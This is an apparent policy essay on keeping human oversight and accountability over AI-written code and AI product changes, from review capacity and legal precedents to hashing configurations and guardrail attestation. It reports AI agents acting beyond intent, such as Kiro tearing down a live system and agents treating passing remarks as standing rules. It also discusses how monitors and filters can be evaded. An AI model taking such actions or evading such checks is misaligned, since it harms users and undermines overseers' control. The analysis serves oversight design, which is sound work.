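Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved the generated code. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

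Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research, but that humans remained involved, and it found no significant acceleration overall. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code.

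These figures are consistent if people mostly direct and correct code that they don't write. But the 88% measures involvement, which could range from planning a change in detail to typing one correction, and not how often the person understood the result. Someone may also have reviewed and approved the other 12% of changes without contributing to them.

A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that humans would keep oversight. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug successor models. Agents therefore affect the model that executives sign for as well as the product around it. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about this trend. Some observers expect the trend to impair people's ability to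 understand and control AI, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The volume of changes is rising too. On GitHub, where xAI published Grok's prompts, agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March, so the total from people and agents must have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 in six months. Agents therefore added to the number of changes people had to review and didn't just replace human-written ones, although many of these projects probably have no reviewer.

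### How well people check an agent's work

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, summarize experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and explanations did not reliably make them more discerning. They propose that trust grows with each satisfactory result, faster than the evidence justifies, because serious failures are too rare to correct it. They call the gap between trust and evidence "calibration debt". Their article is a perspective piece, and the experiments concern AI advice in general. Code reviewers may do better because they can run the code, while a person weighing a medical recommendation usually can't test it.

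Human review of human work is also an imperfect standard. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) discusses a Microsoft outage in November 2026. A fix that Microsoft shipped in July contained a bug that stayed in its servers worldwide for more than three months before causing trouble. The company said AI agents were not involved, and Woodruff infers that the old process of design, review and testing missed the bug. The caching bug in Claude Code also passed human and automated review.

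A company could test its reviewers by slipping 20 changes with known faults into the queue over a month, blocking their release, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve 18 of the 20, their approval is weak evidence that the other changes they signed that month are sound.

### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each spend two hours a day on reviews, or 1,200 minutes in all. A careful review, which includes running the change and asking what it is for, takes 30 minutes, while just reading the change takes 10.

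| Changes per day | Minutes for each | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | Read it, run it and question its purpose |
| 100 | 12 | Read it |
| 240 | 5 | Read the summary and skim the code |
| 1,200 | 1 | Approve it |

Approval becomes a formality when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad change as a good one. Here that probably happens above 120 changes a day, when reviewers no longer have time to read everything they approve. This would not be visible in the approval records, which would look the same at 40 changes a day as at 1,200.

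Reviewers could insist on spending 30 minutes on each change. At 100 changes a day, the queue would then grow by 60 a day. After 20 working days, 1,200 changes would be waiting, or 30 days of reviewing work, and managers would face great pressure to clear them. Hiring more reviewers could also solve the problem, but careful review of 240 changes a day would take 60 reviewers.

The company could instead sort the changes by whether they could affect safety. If 15% could, reviewers would need 450 minutes to check those 15 out of 100 carefully. In the remaining 750 minutes, they could carefully check 25 of the other 85, picked at random to test whether the sorting works. At 240 changes a day, they would have time to sample only 4 of the 204 classed as harmless. Above about 267 a day, the safety-related changes alone would require more time than the reviewers have.

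An AI reviewer has no such limit, but it may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, especially if the same model does both jobs. DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action should never be its sole approver and auditor. Using a different model for review would help, as would automatic tests that neither agent can edit.

### Amazon's reported rule on senior approval

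In March 2026 Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. A briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Fortune (2026) also reported the rule as one of several new restrictions on how engineers use AI.

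Amazon disputed that AI-written code had caused the outages. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was a "user error" which its systems had allowed to spread too far. It also said that reviewing such incidents was a routine part of the weekly meeting. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents this reply alongside internal documents that mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes".

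The two accounts are closer than they look. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon can fairly say that AI didn't write faulty code, but the agent's advice contributed to the error, so calling the cause "unrelated to AI" goes too far.

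A similar argument had taken place in February over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, says that Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system in December 2025, interrupting a cost-tracking service in mainland China. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a user who had misconfigured access controls. That may well be correct, but it means an access setting let an agent do something nobody intended.

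The reported rule could miss the incident that involved AI, because an engineer who follows an agent's bad advice but types the code personally might not think of the change as AI-assisted. The rule also needs senior engineers with time to spare. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, according to the Financial Times.

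Amazon has since described engineers' work with less reference to the tool. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline in October under which the outcome matters most. By that standard, an engineer could hardly excuse a bad release by saying an agent wrote it. Releases can also be fast. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that one Amazon team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

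### Instructions that outlast their authors

The old wiki page kept influencing Amazon's engineers after it was out of date. Agents also take instructions from prompts, configuration files and saved memories, which can stay in use long after the person who wrote them has changed jobs.

Organizations used to build many of their rules into software that enforced approvals and kept logs. Now an employee can tell an agent in plain language when to escalate an insurance claim or how to rank suppliers. Such a rule may have no owner, version history or test record, and perhaps nobody checks whether it still matches official policy. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) calls the resulting burden "rule debt". The organization remains responsible for every decision the agent makes under these rules.

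Suppose the homework company's product manager, during a busy week in March, tells the coding agent not to send prompt edits of fewer than ten lines to the safety officer. She leaves the company in June. In October the agent is still following the instruction, and the safety officer has never heard of it. A new employee might have asked why the exception existed, but the agent applies it without asking, perhaps hundreds of times.

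An agent may also follow a rule that nobody meant to write. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to skip the slow tests during an outage, and the agent might save this as a general preference. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" when an agent later treats a passing remark as established knowledge. They don't claim to know how common this is.

There are several proposals for dealing with such instructions:

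- Hydari and Muzaffar would have organizations list them, give each an owner and a version history, test them, and compare them with official policy. The product manager's exception would then pass to someone else when she left.
- Kasneci and Kasneci would keep authorization outside the model. The agent could propose an edit, but separate software would decide whether it needed a person's consent, and would record which policy allowed it. The exception would have no force, whoever had written it.
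- DeBardeleben relies on independent monitoring and later review, which might reveal a run of unreviewed prompt edits even if nobody had found the instruction behind them.

All three arguments are theoretical, and none includes a trial in a working company. An inventory addresses ownership most directly, but it covers only the rules people find and will probably miss many of the memories agents save for themselves. External authorization also works against rules nobody has found, provided someone has correctly decided which actions need consent. A company would do best to start with external authorization for its most dangerous actions and build the inventory more slowly.

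Owning a rule also takes time. If a company has 1,000 standing instructions and their owners spend half an hour a year on each, that is 500 hours, about a quarter of one employee's working year. Expiry dates would make this work harder to neglect, because an exception would lapse if nobody renewed it. But they would be dangerous for protective instructions. If the line about self-harm expired because its owner had left, the assistant's behavior could change without anyone having edited its instructions.

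## Who is blamed when the person who signed lacked control

If a coding agent deletes the homework assistant's line about self-harm and a child gets a bad answer as a result, the parents could blame the safety officer, the engineer, the colleague who approved the code or the chief executive. Philosophers and sociologists argued about such cases long before AI agents existed, and British courts and regulators have decided some real ones.

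### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, which makes it hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever heads the hierarchy and to blame the group as a whole.

Thompson's alternative, set out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), is to hold a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Most of his argument is about excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because every possible replacement could say the same, and nobody would be responsible. "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were unpleasant. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate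 nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely.

By these tests, the engineer helped cause the harm, but she can reasonably say that nobody had told her what the deleted lines were for. The safety officer could not have stopped an edit she didn't know about. The chief executive has the weakest excuse, despite being the least directly involved in the edit, because anyone who makes engineers answerable for speed and lets them change safety instructions alone should expect one of them to delete the wrong line.

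Thompson concedes that blame fairly shared among individuals may still fall far short of the harm an organization has done. He would therefore give specific people the job of finding and correcting defects in how the organization works, so that someone is answerable if a known defect causes harm again. These people should be independent and know the organization well, but it is difficult to find people who are both because insiders know the most.

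Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. Some of the apparent shortfall comes from describing the outcome too broadly, as Thompson himself recognizes. Perhaps nobody at the homework company is responsible for everything that happened to its pupils, but somebody is responsible for not requiring that the safety officer see prompt edits. Blaming one person also does not leave less blame for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher John Ladd argued that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's.

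### Excuses that computers make available

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it harder to hold people accountable. People normally blame someone who caused a harm and was at fault, and she described four barriers to doing so. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, revisited them for machine learning:

- Many hands contribute to a system, so each person can point to the others.
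- Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, so nobody is at fault for them.
- People blame the computer as if it were a moral actor.
- Companies own and profit from software without accepting liability for the harm it does.

xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came close to the second, since it blamed a code update and named nobody. Saying that a model "went rogue" is an example of the third.

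A serious objection is that some bugs are unavoidable. Programmers who expect blame for every error have a reason to hide errors, which makes the software more dangerous. But a company can be blameless for having a bug and still be at fault for failing to look for it, tell customers or fix it. Nissenbaum also recommended strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. That would compensate victims even when no individual deserves blame.

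### The moral crumple zone

People also make the opposite mistake of blaming a human for what a machine did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

She first argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators. Rules often leave responsibility where it was. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. In an emergency, operators whose skills have faded from lack of use have to take over. Afterwards, journalists and investigators focus on the last thing a human did.

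At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct indicator of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a pilot had raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning, which started again each time a pilot began to correct the angle.

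Elish accepts that blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had been studying the failures for months, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong.

People can also excuse operators too readily. Elish herself says the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Calling the blame misplaced requires a standard for how much blame they deserved. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether the job required too much of the operator or gave them conflicting duties.

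This test gives a mixed result for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's factory-installed automatic braking was off. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charge. She was at fault for watching television, but people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours when they seldom have to intervene, and Uber had given her that job.

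Experiments give only partial support to the idea that people blame the human:

- In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in similar roles.
- Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people about a mistake by a two-member bank lending team. Across four studies, they held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that human.
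- Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 mock jurors divide the fault for accidents involving AI. At first, 36% gave some to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault. The AI's share often moved to the victim or the user instead of the company, in 27% to 73% of these cases depending on the method of calculation.

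All three used imagined cases, and none tested blame for an employee who had approved the system. An operator attracts blame by being close to the accident, whereas a signer may be far from it but is named on a document.

### How much evidence there is for nominal responsibility

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) include nominal responsibility in a framework of conditions that make accountability for AI unachievable. They object that earlier work treated Nissenbaum's barriers separately and assumed that better standards or audits could remove them. They argue that some conditions are built into how people, systems and institutions are arranged. For example, an AI agent cannot experience punishment, so no reform will make punishing it meaningful.

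They developed the framework in three stages. A database search returned 472 papers, and after screening them and following citations, they analyzed 15. They then reread 27 interviews with AI professionals, conducted for a broader project, and ended up with 20 conditions in nine categories. Finally, they turned the conditions into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers.

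The evidence for nominal responsibility is six of the 563 passages, three from the papers and three from the interviews. These counts measure how much material supports each condition, not how often it occurs, so the low number doesn't mean that nominal responsibility is rare. But six passages are too few to show that it is common or to describe the forms it takes.

The OpenClaw exercise adds little. The framework's answers record nominal responsibility as present because there is no central off switch, but they also record that the project has no designated owner, and responsibility can be nominal only if someone formally holds it. It is also doubtful that nominal responsibility makes accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", because a company can give the responsible person the missing authority or move the responsibility to someone who has it. The researchers place their conditions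 on a scale and accept that changing the arrangements could resolve most of them.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal is much better evidence of what can happen to people who are held responsible for a system they don't control. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied and run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they cover it. Their contract made them liable only for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated shortfalls as debts.

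Subpostmasters also had to sign off their accounts at the end of each period to keep trading. Horizon offered no way to dispute a figure on the screen. Some who could not explain a shortfall certified accounts they did not believe, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. Others faced charges of theft or fraud. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself brought. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

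Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded an £8,000 transfer of cash. When the screen did not respond as expected, the subpostmaster pressed the key repeatedly, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found that the same bug had occurred many times in the previous five years.

Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts from their own offices. An internal Fujitsu document from 2002 said that support staff had "unrestricted and unaudited privileged access", apart from manual procedures that required a manager to sign off before staff changed data at a branch. In 2011 the Post Office's auditors recommended stronger change control and closer review of privileged access. Deloitte, a consulting firm, told the Post Office in 2014 that some Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts.

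The Post Office denied that remote access was possible. In January 2015, before a parliamentary hearing, its chief executive, Paula Vennells, emailed colleagues to ask whether it was. "What is the true answer?" she wrote, adding that she hoped it was not. That summer, after a BBC documentary featured a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, the Post Office said that nobody could edit the transactions that branches had recorded.

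A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Roll testified that Fujitsu staff had inserted transactions into branch accounts, and a Fujitsu witness who had disputed parts of his evidence later accepted that he was right. Mr Justice Fraser ruled for the subpostmasters in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). He found that bugs could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had made it. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by the subpostmasters' barristers, concludes that a party must advance a realistic case supported by careful evidence.

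The judgment did not establish that a Fujitsu employee had caused each shortfall, or that senior executives knew everything their engineers did. However, the first volume of the report from Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry, published in July 2025, found that some senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. It said that the Post Office had nevertheless maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

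The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. Fujitsu's liability has taken longer to settle. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

Subpostmasters were in Elish's crumple zone, and the Post Office also demanded money from them, investigated and prosecuted them, and controlled their access to the data that might have cleared them. A safety officer at an AI company is unlikely to face anything comparable. But if the supplier changed the model without telling the homework company's officer, she would, like a subpostmaster, have to answer for a result without the records that explained it.

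### Rules that name a responsible person

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators had the opposite problem, because senior bankers could say that failures had happened below them. The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, requires a firm to write a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. The firm must also map how the statements fit together, so that any gaps in responsibility are visible. Regulators approve senior managers before they start.

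If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for that area, but only if they can prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but it dropped that rule before it took effect. Regulators say they consider what the manager knew or should have known at the time and how well the manager supervised delegated work.

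The regime's best test on technology involved TSB, a British bank owned by the Spanish group Sabadell. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform that SABIS, another Sabadell company, had built and would run. The data moved successfully, but the platform immediately failed. Customers lost access to branch, telephone, online and mobile services, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

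In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He did not build or run the platform. The regulator faulted him for not ensuring that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's ability to do the job, and for not getting enough assurance that SABIS was ready. SABIS used dozens of suppliers of its own, and its assurances depended partly on theirs.

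A subpostmaster had no way to inspect Fujitsu's work, whereas Abarca could have demanded evidence from SABIS and advised TSB's board to wait. His case suggests that a named person can fairly be held responsible for a supplier they don't run, provided they can check its claims and withhold approval. His position was still awkward because TSB's owner also owned SABIS, and a statement of responsibilities doesn't remove that kind of pressure.

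There is little evidence that the regime changes conduct. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behavior. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and they can mistake better record-keeping for better behavior. Fines on individuals have been rare, which could mean that managers became careful or that cases are hard to prove. The rules reached banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019, so researchers could compare failures in each group before and after. Brexit and the pandemic would complicate that comparison.

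Relying heavily on sanctions can also deter AI developers from dealing with accountability on their own initiative, while rewards can encourage it, according to related research cited by Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues.

In July 2025 the British Treasury and the regulators proposed lightening the regime by reducing the number of posts that need advance approval and letting firms report changes in managers' responsibilities less often. The Treasury aimed to halve the regime's burden on firms. Less paperwork needn't weaken accountability, but a statement of responsibilities that is months out of date could name someone who has already handed over the work.

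### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues would have AI companies publish who can stop a system, who outside the company checks its decisions, and what happens when AI develops faster than people can check it. To count as an answer, each reply must contain four things:

1. A named person who owns the decision. A committee or job title isn't enough.
2. The date on which the arrangement took or will take effect.
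3. A number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
4. A stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

The last requirement is the most useful, because a company can write a convincing policy without finding out whether its off switch works. The company can also give an embarrassing but informative answer, such as "we have not yet stopped anything". The number of decisions changed after challenges is easier to manipulate. If outsiders praise a company for changing 30 decisions, staff can raise 30 trivial objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such gaming and want outsiders to keep the logs.

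By this standard, the companies' current documents are incomplete. Anthropic's policy identifies who decides and is dated, but it doesn't report how many decisions were changed after a challenge. OpenAI did stop training for two weeks in 2026, but that is little evidence of how quickly it could reverse a prompt edit on a Sunday night. A company should test a stop for each kind of change it makes.

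Three larger measures would follow:

- Companies would record each consequential decision before acting on it. They would also register every AI agent with an owner, a purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.
- An outside supervisor, paid from a common fund, would work inside each laboratory and could halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.
- Each laboratory would publish how long a system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it.

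A laboratory could start publishing alone, but the supervisor's power to stop it would need a contract and eventually a law.

The proposal draws on 50 older arrangements, from football referees to the two-key rule for nuclear weapons. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that these are illustrations and do not prove that the measures would work for AI. Some of the older arrangements failed, including the outside audit of Enron's accounts. The researchers disclose that three of them also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The proposal takes few enough resources to be worth trying, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents accidents.

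Whether naming an owner for each consequential decision helps depends partly on which decisions count as consequential. If a company must name an owner for every small change, the names will soon mean as little as approvals given after a one-minute review. But the record will leave out prompt edits if the company names owners only for new models.

### Naming people without making scapegoats

A company could satisfy all these rules by putting a junior safety officer's name on everything and dismissing her after the first scandal. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want the named person to be senior, and reviewers to judge the decision by what people knew at the time, not by how it turned out. Otherwise, they warn, officials will behave like a surgeon who keeps a good record by refusing the sickest patients.

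Leaving names out has drawbacks too. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, partly because one of its leaders expected newspapers to write only about the blame. Thompson argues that a report holding no individuals responsible is a poor guide for the next official who has to decide.

A better protection is to give the named person real powers and to check them before anything goes wrong. The cases suggest five:

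| Power | Where it was missing | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| See every change, including a supplier's | Subpostmasters could not see what Fujitsu inserted | Make a harmless change and time how long the named person takes to learn of it |
| Hold back a change | The homework company's safety officer had no say over Saturday's edit | Submit a change that she should refuse, and see whether it ships |
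| Stop the system and restore the old version | The radiologists in Cleveland could not simply switch back | Run a timed drill with an outside observer |
| Obtain independent evidence | Operators at Three Mile Island relied on a misleading reading | Have her order a test that no manager has requested, and see whether it happens |
| Refuse without punishment, and appeal over a superior's head | The French workshop head was told to drop his complaint, and soon left | Look at what happened to the last people who refused |

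She does not need to use all these powers personally. An engineer can stop the system for her, as long as the engineer is on duty and must obey her. She also needs enough time and staff to use her powers.

If the company will not grant one of these powers, her statement of responsibilities should say so and name the executive who refused. That executive then answers for harm that the missing power would have prevented. For example, if the homework company's chief executive decides that prompt edits can skip the safety officer, the chief executive should be responsible for the risk of those edits.

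The record also needs the name of whoever makes each change. Otherwise the company would give the officer more control while the engineer kept hers without any accountability for it. The engineer should answer for what she can judge, such as whether she declared that an edit touched a safety instruction, not for effects that only a specialist could have foreseen.

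## Tying an approval to the system that is running

A safety officer who can hold back a change also needs to know that customers are using the version she approved. In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order servers was running different code from the others.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital used an automated router to send customers' orders to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, and Knight wrote new router code for it. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight installed this code in stages from July 27. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a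 check.

The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when the customer's order was filled.

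Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

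Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its technologists looked for the fault while the router kept trading. When they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders.

In March, the chief executive had signed an annual certification stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule. The rule required the certification to state that Knight's controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications in a report with a similar error.

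Correct wording in the certification would not have made Knight safer. Staff were still adding key systems to the written description of controls when the chief executive signed. The reviews behind the certification never considered whether the router might malfunction or whether unused code on the servers was dangerous, so nothing in the process would have led anyone to look at the eighth server.

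The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC's view that a simple double-check could have averted the losses benefits from hindsight, but the check would have taken little work, since it meant comparing eight servers.

### A change-control process for an AI product

Suppose the homework company wants its safety officer's approval to apply to exactly what pupils use. It first needs an identifier for the whole configuration, because a model name can stay the same while the system behind it changes.

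OpenAI attached a "system fingerprint" to some API replies to identify the setup that produced them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analyzed 69,600 fingerprints, collected over two months in 2026 by repeatedly sending the same request to six model names. Even the most stable model name, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of replies. OpenAI does not say exactly what the fingerprint covers, and some of the variation may have come from hardware, so the model's behavior did not necessarily change 37 times. But a customer couldn't use the fingerprint to check that an approved system was still the same one.

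The homework company can make a better identifier with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. The company hashes its prompt, settings, filters and harness code, lists the results, and hashes the list to get a single string that identifies all the parts together.

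The harness code has to be on the list because it can add text to the prompt, as xAI's did in July 2025. The company rents its model and can't hash the weights, so it lists the supplier's version name and tests the model regularly in case the supplier changes it.

The next step is to test each new configuration. Software can choose the tests by looking at which parts changed.

| What changed | Tests before approval |
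|---|---|
| Wording of an error message | Automatic software checks |
| System prompt or thinking level | Broad tests of the assistant, including conversations about self-harm |
| Safety filter | Harmful requests it should block, and homework questions it should let through |
| Harness code | Software checks, plus long, interrupted and resumed conversations |
| Fine-tune or supplier's new model | All of the above, plus subjects unrelated to the training examples |

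These tests should be broad, like Anthropic's new checks on Claude Code's prompt, and should run on the complete configuration because edits can interact.

Someone other than the author then approves the exact string. If the author improves a sentence afterwards, the string no longer matches the approved one and the author has to ask again. The safety officer has time to review only so many changes properly, so she should approve those that could affect safety, while a colleague can approve the rest.

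The deployment system rejects any configuration that isn't on the list of current approvals. It has to keep checking every server, not just the ones that receive a release. At Knight, a check on new releases would have passed the seven servers that were updated correctly and never examined the eighth. Old approvals also have to expire, because someone had presumably approved Power Peg years earlier. A server with an outdated configuration string should receive no customer traffic until someone fixes it.

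Gradual release limits the damage from faults that tests miss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reports that OpenAI deployed a service for collecting performance data that took down the management software in most of its large computing clusters within four minutes. Trying the service on one cluster first would probably have confined the failure.

But a company has to know what the first cluster does. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty change to a cluster that mainly handled low-priority work but also handled some customer traffic. Errors in ChatGPT's search rose for about 35 minutes. Knight's staged rollout was little help because the exchange's program didn't begin until August 1, so the new code apparently had no eligible customer orders to handle before then.

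Gradual release is also poor at revealing rare failures. If the homework assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and 1 in 1,000 mentions self-harm, a release to 1% of pupils will include about one such conversation a day. If an edit makes the assistant fail in 1 in 20 of these conversations, the first failure will take 20 days to appear, on average. The company therefore needs to test the edited assistant on many invented conversations about self-harm before release.

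A log that the people involved can't edit records who wrote, approved and released each configuration, and where it ran. Someone on duty also has to be responsible for reading the warnings, because Knight's 97 emails recorded the problem accurately and in real time but weren't enough to stop it.

Finally, the company needs to be able to restore an earlier configuration as a whole, and it should practice doing so. Knight's technologists restored old code while orders still carried a flag whose meaning had changed. The homework company could make a similar mistake if it restored last week's prompt but kept a filter that someone had since loosened to suit the newer prompt.

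### What remote attestation adds to a hash

A hash identifies a file, but parents and regulators still have to trust the company when it says that this file produced a reply. Remote attestation replaces some of that trust with evidence from hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used it to prove that an AI agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter, or guardrail. Their method has four steps:

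1. The developer loads a program containing the filter into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. The hardware hashes the program.
2. The program runs the agent and the filter on a user's question. It then hashes the question and the reply together.
3. The hardware puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot use to forge one.
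4. The user checks the signature, computes the expected hash of the program from its public source code, and compares it with the one in the document. The user does the same for the question and reply.

The researchers altered the filter's code, the signed document or the reply 210 times, and the checks caught every alteration. Generating replies and running filters took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the ordinary one. Their program called outside models through APIs, so these figures don't indicate what it would cost to run a large model this way. Users had to trust Amazon, which supplied the isolated environment.

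A valid attestation doesn't mean the reply is safe. In Jin and colleagues' tests, one of the filters caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof would be equally valid for the replies that filter missed. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter and learn to get around it. The agent and its prompt were secret and weren't included in the program's hash, so the developer could rewrite the prompt without invalidating the proof.

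Ristea and Mavroudis would include the whole configuration in the attestation, so that any change to the configuration produced a different attestation. They acknowledge that this would not stop a provider who controls the entire attestation infrastructure. Their approach would also require hardware and key management that AI services don't yet have at commercial scale.

A hash or an attestation can establish which test results apply to the system that is running, but neither can show how that system behaves, so a company still needs good tests. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 could have passed both checks, because it was the version the company had approved.

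### Checking a provider from outside

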